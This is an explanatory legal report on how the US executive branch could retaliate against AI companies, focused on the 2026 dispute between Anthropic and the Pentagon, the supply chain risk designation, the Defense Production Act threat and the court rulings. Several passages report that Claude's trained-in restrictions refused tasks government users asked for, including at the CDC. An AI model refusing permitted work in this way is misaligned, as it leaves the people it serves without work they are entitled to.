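# How the US executive branch could retaliate against AI companies: supply chain risk designations, export controls and other tools

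## The government as customer and regulator, and what counts as retaliation

The US executive branch has many legal powers over AI companies. It can refuse to buy a company's products, require a licence to export them, and in an emergency order the company to accept government work. Congress created these powers for purposes such as careful spending and national defence. An official could also use them to punish a company for its opinions, which American law calls retaliation and forbids. The same order can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the official signed it.

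The question of what counts as retaliation became practical in early 2026, when President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had a contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic trains the Claude models and is one of the few frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a clause allowing it to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The administration then banned the company from federal work and declared it a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems.

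Anthropic sued, and two federal courts have reached different conclusions about whether the government retaliated. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures were unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, a divided panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's speech played no part in the decision (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

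### Buyer, regulator, holder of emergency powers

As a buyer, the government has nearly the freedom of a private customer. The Supreme Court said in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. Procurement rules on competition and fair dealing narrow that freedom somewhat, but no company has a right to a federal contract. The government has this freedom because it needs tools that suit its operations, and a company that loses its business can still sell to everybody else. According to the March 2026 ruling excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, all parties, including Anthropic, accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a vendor willing to allow all lawful uses.

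When the government acts as a regulator, it restricts a company's dealings with other people, so it needs a statute behind each restriction. The company cannot opt out of regulation the way it can decline a sale when it dislikes a customer's terms. The main example for AI is export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses.

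Emergency powers go further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him restrict dealings that involve foreign interests once he has declared an emergency. Congress wrote both laws broadly because it could not foresee the emergencies, and the president himself makes the finding that triggers them.

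The government's roles as customer and regulator overlap in practice, partly because it is such a large customer. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, it is acting as a buyer. If it forbids a contractor from building Claude into a weapon system that the Pentagon is paying for, it is arguably still acting as a buyer, because it is specifying what goes into the product. But if it tells the same contractor to stop using Claude in its own accounting department, the order doesn't concern anything the Pentagon is buying. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew the line about here, between "contractual power" and "sovereign power". She added that making a public example of one company is a sovereign act, because the aim is to change how other companies behave.

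### The ordinary way to exclude a contractor

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, lets agencies exclude a supplier they no longer trust. Debarment excludes a company for a fixed period, and suspension excludes it immediately while an investigation or court case runs. Both normally apply across the whole executive branch, and agencies may impose them only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment".

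An official can debar a company after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, tax evasion, antitrust violations in bidding and similar offences. Without either, the official needs evidence making it more likely than not that the company did something such as wilfully failing to perform a contract, or that it owes more than $10,000 in overdue federal tax. The official can also cite any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility", roughly its honesty and competence today. The listed grounds do not include criticising an agency or refusing a proposed clause. An official might try to treat a refusal as one of the unlisted causes, but would have to defend that reading in the proceedings.

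| | Debarment | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Conviction or civil judgment, or a preponderance of the evidence | "Adequate evidence", such as an indictment |
| Chance to answer | 30 days from the notice, before the final decision | 30 days from the notice, with the exclusion already in force |
| Length | Generally no more than 3 years | 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, unless legal proceedings begin |

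The notice must give reasons specific enough for the company to know which conduct the agency objects to. If the company's answer raises a genuine dispute over important facts, the agency must normally let the company appear with a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The official then makes written findings on the disputed facts. Even if there are grounds for acting against the company, the official should consider whether it investigated the problem, cooperated and fixed it.

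A company loses access to new contracts as soon as an agency proposes debarment, before anyone has read the company's reply. A suspended company can be denied a hearing if the Justice Department advises that one would prejudice a pending case. But agencies may let existing contracts continue, and other contractors may still buy the company's off-the-shelf commercial products and give it other subcontracts of up to $45,000.

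The supply chain statutes let the government act faster. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), the defence procurement law behind the first designation of Anthropic, the defence secretary must consult his officials, make a written determination and notify Congress, but he need not warn the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California supposed that Congress left out the usual protections because it was thinking of foreign saboteurs, who generally have no due process rights. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the basis of the second designation, does require notice and a chance to respond, but the D.C. Circuit explained that an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may act first and hear the company afterwards.

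### The test for retaliation

An agency can usually let a contract lapse for no particular reason, but not because the contractor wrote a hostile newspaper column. A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment therefore has to prove why it lost a contract or other benefit, but not that it had a right to it.

Courts first ask whether the company's speech is protected. A company's views on a matter of public concern, such as how the military should use AI, get the strongest protection. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, relying on *Janus*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about public-sector unions that treated contract bargaining as capable of raising questions of great public concern. The appeals court in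 Washington also accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced that passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The company must also show that the government harmed it enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again. Losing a contract can suffice under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr, a rubbish hauler in Wabaunsee County, Kansas, criticised the county board at its meetings and in the local papers, and the board ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from termination for their speech, much as it protects public employees. It left open whether a company that has only bid for work has the same protection.

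Under *Umbehr*, when an agency acts as an employer or a buyer, a court also weighs the value of the speech against the agency's interest in getting its work done. Lawyers call this the *Pickering* balance, after a 1968 case about a schoolteacher. A buyer can therefore sometimes win even though it acted because of the speech, if the speech did enough damage to the working relationship. Judge Lin held that the balance did not apply to the measures against Anthropic, because they went well beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have lost under it anyway.

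In retaliation cases, the parties mostly dispute causation. The company has to show that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. Officials seldom admit this, so judges look at how soon the action followed the speech, what officials said about the company, and whether the officials' stated reason fits what they did.

*Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977) deals with decisions that have more than one motive. Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure in Ohio, had told a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board declined to renew his contract and gave both incidents as reasons. The Supreme Court did not want a bad employee to gain job security by saying something controversial shortly before his review, so it held that the board would not be liable if it proved that it would have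 made the same decision without the radio call. Under this test, an agency can't defend itself just by showing that it had an innocent reason on which it could have acted.

The two Anthropic rulings apply these ideas somewhat differently. Judge Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. In the passage of the other ruling that Reason printed, the company must prove that its speech caused the action. The majority found no causal connection, so the government never had to prove that it would have acted anyway. This difference matters when motives are mixed and the evidence is close, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

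*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns pressure that officials apply through third parties. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it, in one case by hinting at leniency over unrelated violations. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It rejected Vullo's defence that she had targeted only business relationships. The case is relevant to AI companies because much of their federal business goes through cloud providers and defence contractors, whom an official can pressure without contacting the developer.

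### The test applied to an invented vendor

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a translation model to a border agency. Its founder publishes articles attacking the agency's treatment of asylum seekers. That same month, the agency asks all its translation vendors to accept a clause letting it keep recordings of interviews indefinitely. Larkfield refuses, and the agency ends the contract.

Larkfield can easily show protected speech and harm. On causation, suppose that two other vendors that had published nothing about the agency also refused the clause and lost their contracts. The agency then has a nearly complete defence, and probably keeps it even if an email shows that an official was delighted to be rid of the founder. Suppose instead that the agency worked out a compromise with a vendor that refused the clause but had published nothing about it. That comparison suggests that the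 agency would not have dropped Larkfield over the clause alone, even though it could have.

Suppose next that the agency also bars Larkfield from selling to any other department, and tells the airlines that fly its officers to stop using Larkfield's software. The refused clause explains why the contract ended, but not why the agency instructed the airlines, whose booking systems have nothing to do with interview recordings. A ruling on retaliation therefore depends a good deal on whether the judge considers one measure or all of them together. Judge Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban, an order to defence contractors and a designation, while the appeals court was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. That difference explains part of the disagreement between the courts, though I don't think it explains all of it.

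The case is hardest when the founder's articles explain why Larkfield will not sign, because the refusal and the speech then express the same position. An agency that says it objects only to the refusal is claiming that it would have treated a silent refusal the same way, a claim that has not been tested. Government lawyers made this claim about Anthropic. The appeals court believed it because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Lin did not, because the Pentagon had also tolerated the company's contract restrictions for years, and acted the day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly criticised the government's position.

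### Due process and review of agency action

A company can also object to how the government made its decision. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. To show that a stigma deprived it of liberty, the company must also show that it lost a legal right, and courts have accepted the right to compete for government contracts as one. In the standard example, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials posted the names of "excessive" drinkers, and shops could no longer sell them alcohol. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. A real emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company later.

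Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a judge can also set aside a final agency action if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, for instance by ignoring an important part of the problem or giving reasons that contradict its own evidence. The judge relies mainly on the record the agency compiled and does not substitute her own policy views. Motive is secondary in these cases. An agency can lose because it documented its decision poorly, even if it did not retaliate against anyone, and good documentation does not rule out retaliation. Judges also give officials more leeway on national security, and some statutes restrict who may sue and where.

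### The Anthropic dispute up to 26 February 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations for a long time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose account of these events the parties mostly did not dispute, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

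In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

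Hegseth made the demand general on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda meant to bring AI into the military at wartime speed. The instruction covered all vendors, which helps the government's case that it was pursuing a purchasing policy. It does not prove that case, though, because it came after Anthropic had begun to resist the term.

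Anthropic had a separate reason for each exception. On surveillance, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people at once. The government could therefore do much of what worried the company while keeping a promise to stay within the law. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day prove vital to defence, but he objected mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

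The Pentagon's case is about who decides what the military may do. Congress and the courts set limits, and the commander in chief and his officials answer for the choices they make within them. A vendor's usage policy adds limits that no legislature passed. In an April post quoted by WFMD, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told reporters, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), that the administration would make sure troops had the tools they needed and never depended on the "ideological whims" of technology executives.

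The Pentagon also had practical concerns. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A military planner would understandably find that intolerable. The D.C. Circuit accepted two further concerns. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

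Anthropic had answers to these points. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas use. The military usage policy was a contractual promise that the company could not enforce technically. This last answer does not fully resolve the concern, because a model's training might cause it to refuse a task regardless of the contract, though the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it.

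Michael also wrote, in a memorandum dated 2 March, that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued, and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. The administration had already announced its measures by then. Judge Lin found nothing in the record from before the negotiations became public about untrustworthiness or supply chain risk.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners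 and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover if it did. The next morning, a few hours before the deadline, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that the company had also said it was not walking away from the talks.

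## The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. He never carried out the threat, but it was his most far-reaching because it would have forced the company to work for the Pentagon on terms it had rejected, while the other penalties would have made the company lose customers.

According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer to the meeting with Amodei. A Pentagon official said Hegseth would use the Act to compel Anthropic "regardless of if they want to or not" (The Deep Dive, 2026).

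Officials were less clear about how they would use the Defense Production Act. Axios reported that Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Act, but a senior official quoted in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* said Hegseth would do both. Accounts of the order also described two different demands, which the law treats quite differently. The official who spoke to Axios wanted to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The sources for Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) said only that the Pentagon would use the existing software whether or not the company agreed.

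Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon argued publicly that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as its spokesman, Sean Parnell, put it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A senior official also said that legality was "the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", according to ARY News' *US Defense Dept gives Anthropic Friday deadline to drop AI curbs*. In private, the Pentagon also felt some urgency, because Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems. A defence official told Axios before the meeting, "We need them and we need them now."

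Democratic senators Warren and Kim, who sit on the committee that oversees the Act, objected at once. They said in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies and protect national security.

When the deadline passed on 27 February, the administration chose the federal ban and the supply chain designation instead of invoking the Act. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, August 2026) describes uses of the Act under Trump, including for minerals and energy projects, but no order to an AI company.

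### What the Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, it let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. The president can therefore still use the Act to make a company sell him something, but not to seize the company's property.

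Title I contains the Act's powers to compel companies. An agency can put a priority rating on a contract or order, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of its other work. The president can also require a company to accept an order if he finds the company capable of filling it. He can allocate goods, services and facilities whenever he thinks this would serve national defence, deciding who gets them, how much and on what conditions. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

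A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for damages over what they did to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Title III provides money, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, to expand the supply of things the country needs for its defence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a typical use, a plan to spend up to $150 million on oil refineries. A company can refuse this money, so Title III would have been no use against Anthropic.

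Title VII contains the act's definitions and several separate powers. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies, recruit a reserve of industry executives for emergencies, and demand information from businesses. President Joe Biden applied the power to demand information to AI in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report on their training runs and on how they protected the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

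The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. But he thought the order was weak support for using Title I, because a developer that files a report still decides what to build and whom to sell it to. He considered Hegseth's threat far more coercive than the reporting duties that Republicans had criticised.

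### Serving the Pentagon first

The simplest order would have required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers. If Anthropic's servers were full and a bank and a military command both wanted to run large jobs, Anthropic would have to run the command's job first under this kind of "rated order", and the bank couldn't recover damages for the delay. Agencies routinely use priority ratings, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein treats their legality as settled.

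Such an order would have done little for Hegseth, though, because the Pentagon already had Claude. It wanted to change what it was allowed to do with the model, not to get faster service.

### Supplying Claude without usage limits

The Pentagon mainly demanded the existing model without the contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Whether Title I covers that demand depends largely on whether Claude without those bans is the same product.

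The government would say that it is, since deleting two clauses from a contract does not change the model's weights or capabilities. Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Anthropic's later argument in court that it could not technically enforce its usage policy somewhat weakens this position, because it suggests that the Pentagon would run the same software either way.

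If Claude is the same product, the government still has to choose between two powers. Anthropic might be able to reject a rated order, because Commerce Department regulations let a supplier do so when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could call its usage policy one of those terms. But the regulations also let the department direct otherwise, so this defence might work only until the department issued a directive.

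The allocation power looks more promising for the government, because the statute lets the president set the "conditions" on which he allocates a service. But presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who describes such broad wording as the kind government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". A judge might apply the wording as written, or might doubt that Congress meant to let the president rewrite the terms of any commercial service.

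According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also requires the president to find, before he uses some of these powers, that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute sets this condition for controlling a material's general distribution, so the government could argue that it does not apply to an order about one customer's terms. If it did apply, Hegseth's remark to Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors would have made the second finding harder to justify.

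Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language favoured the government, which seems right for this demand.

### Retraining Claude to remove its refusals

Deleting the clauses might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, because Claude's training could still have made it refuse some tasks. The government would then have had to make Anthropic retrain the model, and the statute fits that demand much less well.

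A retrained Claude looks like a new product, and it is disputed whether the Act can force a company to make one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act as covering things a company does not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had intended this it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's regulations tend to support his reading, since by default a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that the executive has a vast new power. The Act plainly authorises some compulsion, so the doctrine does not rule out every use of the Act, but it becomes a bigger obstacle the further an order moves from buying existing goods.

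The government could argue from the Act's text that it covers retraining a model, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. An adviser to defence companies suggested to Axios that Anthropic could instead argue that the Act speeds up the supply of commercially available products, whereas the Pentagon's Claude was custom software already tailored to sensitive government work.

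The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, in some cases by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Pentagon would have had a stronger position than the FBI, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. But the Pentagon would still have been asking a company to build something at odds with its own product, and Rozenshtein thinks a court might resist that.

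### Constitutional objections

Anthropic's most distinctive objection to retraining would have been that it compelled speech. If a developer expresses its values by deciding what its model will and won't do, an order to train those values out forces it to express something it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation by social media platforms is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could reply that a model's refusal to help with a weapon is a software function, not an opinion.

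The objection is weaker against an order that removes the contractual limits without requiring changes to the model. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to give military recruiters equal access. The law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court held that a school that hosted recruiters was not endorsing what they said. A company that sells software to the Pentagon does not obviously endorse its missions either.

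The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so Anthropic would have had a serious claim if an order had forced it to hand over Claude's weights. But the clause allows the government to take property if it pays, and a DPA order is a purchase anyway. The dispute would probably have been about the price, and would not have kept the restrictions in place.

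A third objection comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The DPA still included a requisition power then, but Truman did not use it. His lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis, and relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. The Court ruled against him 6–3 because no law authorised the seizure. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with authority from Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

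Whether *Youngstown* would have helped Anthropic depends mostly on the wording of the DPA. It would not have helped against an order that Title I clearly covers, because the president would have been acting with authority from Congress. If Title I does not authorise forced retraining, the president could not easily rely on his role as commander in chief instead, especially since Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953.

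Anthropic would have had to raise all this quickly. Because disobedience is a crime, Bullock expected the company to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only a few days. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to make Anthropic sign, whether or not he would win such a case, and the uncertainty in the law helped him.

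Anthropic would probably have found a retaliation claim harder to win against a DPA order than against the ban, because an order to supply Claude for all lawful uses, unlike a ban on its products, would have given the Pentagon what it said it wanted.

### Essential to defence and a risk to it

In Anthropic's 26 February statement, Amodei called the DPA threat and the threatened designation "inherently contradictory". The designation treats the company as a security risk, while a DPA order treats its product as essential to national security.

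The government's best reply is that depending on an unwilling supplier is itself a risk. If one factory made a valve that every submarine needed, and its owner wanted a say in where the submarines went, the navy would have good reason to force him to deliver this year and to find another factory for next year. The Pentagon was in a somewhat similar position in February 2026. It had recently signed a contract to bring Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, into classified systems, and it was talking to OpenAI and Google, but Axios reported that Claude was ahead in several military applications, such as offensive cyber operations. A DPA order could have kept Claude available until a replacement was ready.

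This reply explains why the Pentagon might want to keep Claude for a while and then drop it, but not why dropping it would require a formal finding of risk, when the Pentagon could have bought from another company. It also works only if officials feared that Anthropic would withhold its model or limit its use. If they feared sabotage, forcing the company to retrain Claude would have been a strange remedy, because Anthropic's own engineers would have done the work.

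### The Act's expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defence law passed that December extended them to 30 September 2026.

A stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, kept the Defense Production Act from lapsing again in September by moving its expiry date to 11 December 2026, and left its powers unchanged (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In early December the Act is therefore still in force, but it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

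A lapse in the Act would not remove every power at once. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts but could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating. Section 707's protection from liability never expires.

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the law to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Under the new condition, Trump would have had to formally declare a national emergency before the Pentagon could use those powers over a contract dispute. That would not have ruled out Hegseth's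 threat, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

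## The federal ban on Anthropic and the San Francisco judgment against it

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then posted an order barring defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under Section 3252. Anthropic challenged all three acts in the federal court in San Francisco on 9 March. The acts affected different people and needed different legal authority. By the end of the case, the government's lawyers had stopped defending the order to contractors.

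### Two posts and a letter

Trump's ban covered the whole executive branch. He cited no statute in the post, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in full. He called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and accused it of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He gave the Pentagon and other agencies using Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

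Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, six months after announcing a deal to supply Claude to all three branches. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, the Treasury removed it, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. These messages later weakened the government's case in court, because in many of them officials gave Trump's post as the reason.

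Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also ordered that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the order barred a firm selling boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting servers to Anthropic. Judge Lin called the order a "secondary boycott", meaning one that put pressure on Anthropic through the companies that trade with it.

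The formal designation was much narrower. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth, dated the day before, that excluded it from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, and the company had 30 days to appeal to the department. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later described the letter's legal effect in similar terms.

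But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, so contractors had both his narrow letter and his sweeping public order. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. He added to the confusion by writing that the prohibition applied to all contracts with defence companies. The Pentagon can choose what runs on its own networks, but Section 3252 alone does not let it impose that choice on every defence contract.

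### What Section 3252 requires

Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared that the global technology trade had left the military exposed to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" could sabotage a national security system, maliciously plant unwanted functions in it or otherwise undermine it, to spy on it or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". When Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied one to an American company.

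Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from providing national security systems, or technology that a contractor builds into them. These systems include those used for intelligence work, for commanding forces and as part of a weapon. The law does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Hegseth could therefore use it to keep Claude out of a targeting system, but not out of the Treasury or a shipbuilder's payroll office.

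The statute and the Pentagon's regulations also prescribe a procedure. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth followed only part of it.

| Requirement | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|
| Consult procurement and other relevant officials, who make a joint recommendation | The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation |
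| Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead |
| Find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security | Hegseth signed this finding on 3 March |
| Find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Hegseth asserted this, but no document names a measure that anyone considered |
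| Notify congressional committees, and discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Hegseth sent six identical letters without the discussion |

Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing supply chain risks in AI. Even if so, the Pentagon had not amended its regulation. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations would have been better placed to judge whether a difficult supplier was also dangerous.

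The obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers would not have covered Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to other companies. Judge Lin responded by citing the federal rule that restricts subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. Her answer is incomplete, because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products and applies only after an agency has begun the process of excluding a company. But Michael had not mentioned subcontracting in his assessment, and the statute required Hegseth to explain the problem to Congress before he acted.

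The government also argued that any procedural mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Judge Lin replied that an agency can use this defence only if a mistake clearly made no difference. Hegseth might have changed his mind if someone had set out the alternatives for him, and Congress might have objected if he had given it the information the law required.

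### The March injunction

Judge Lin first ruled on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and granted the company a preliminary injunction. This kind of order keeps things as they were while a case continues, and to get one a company has to show, among other things, that it will probably win. Duncan's *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk* reports that her opinion rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

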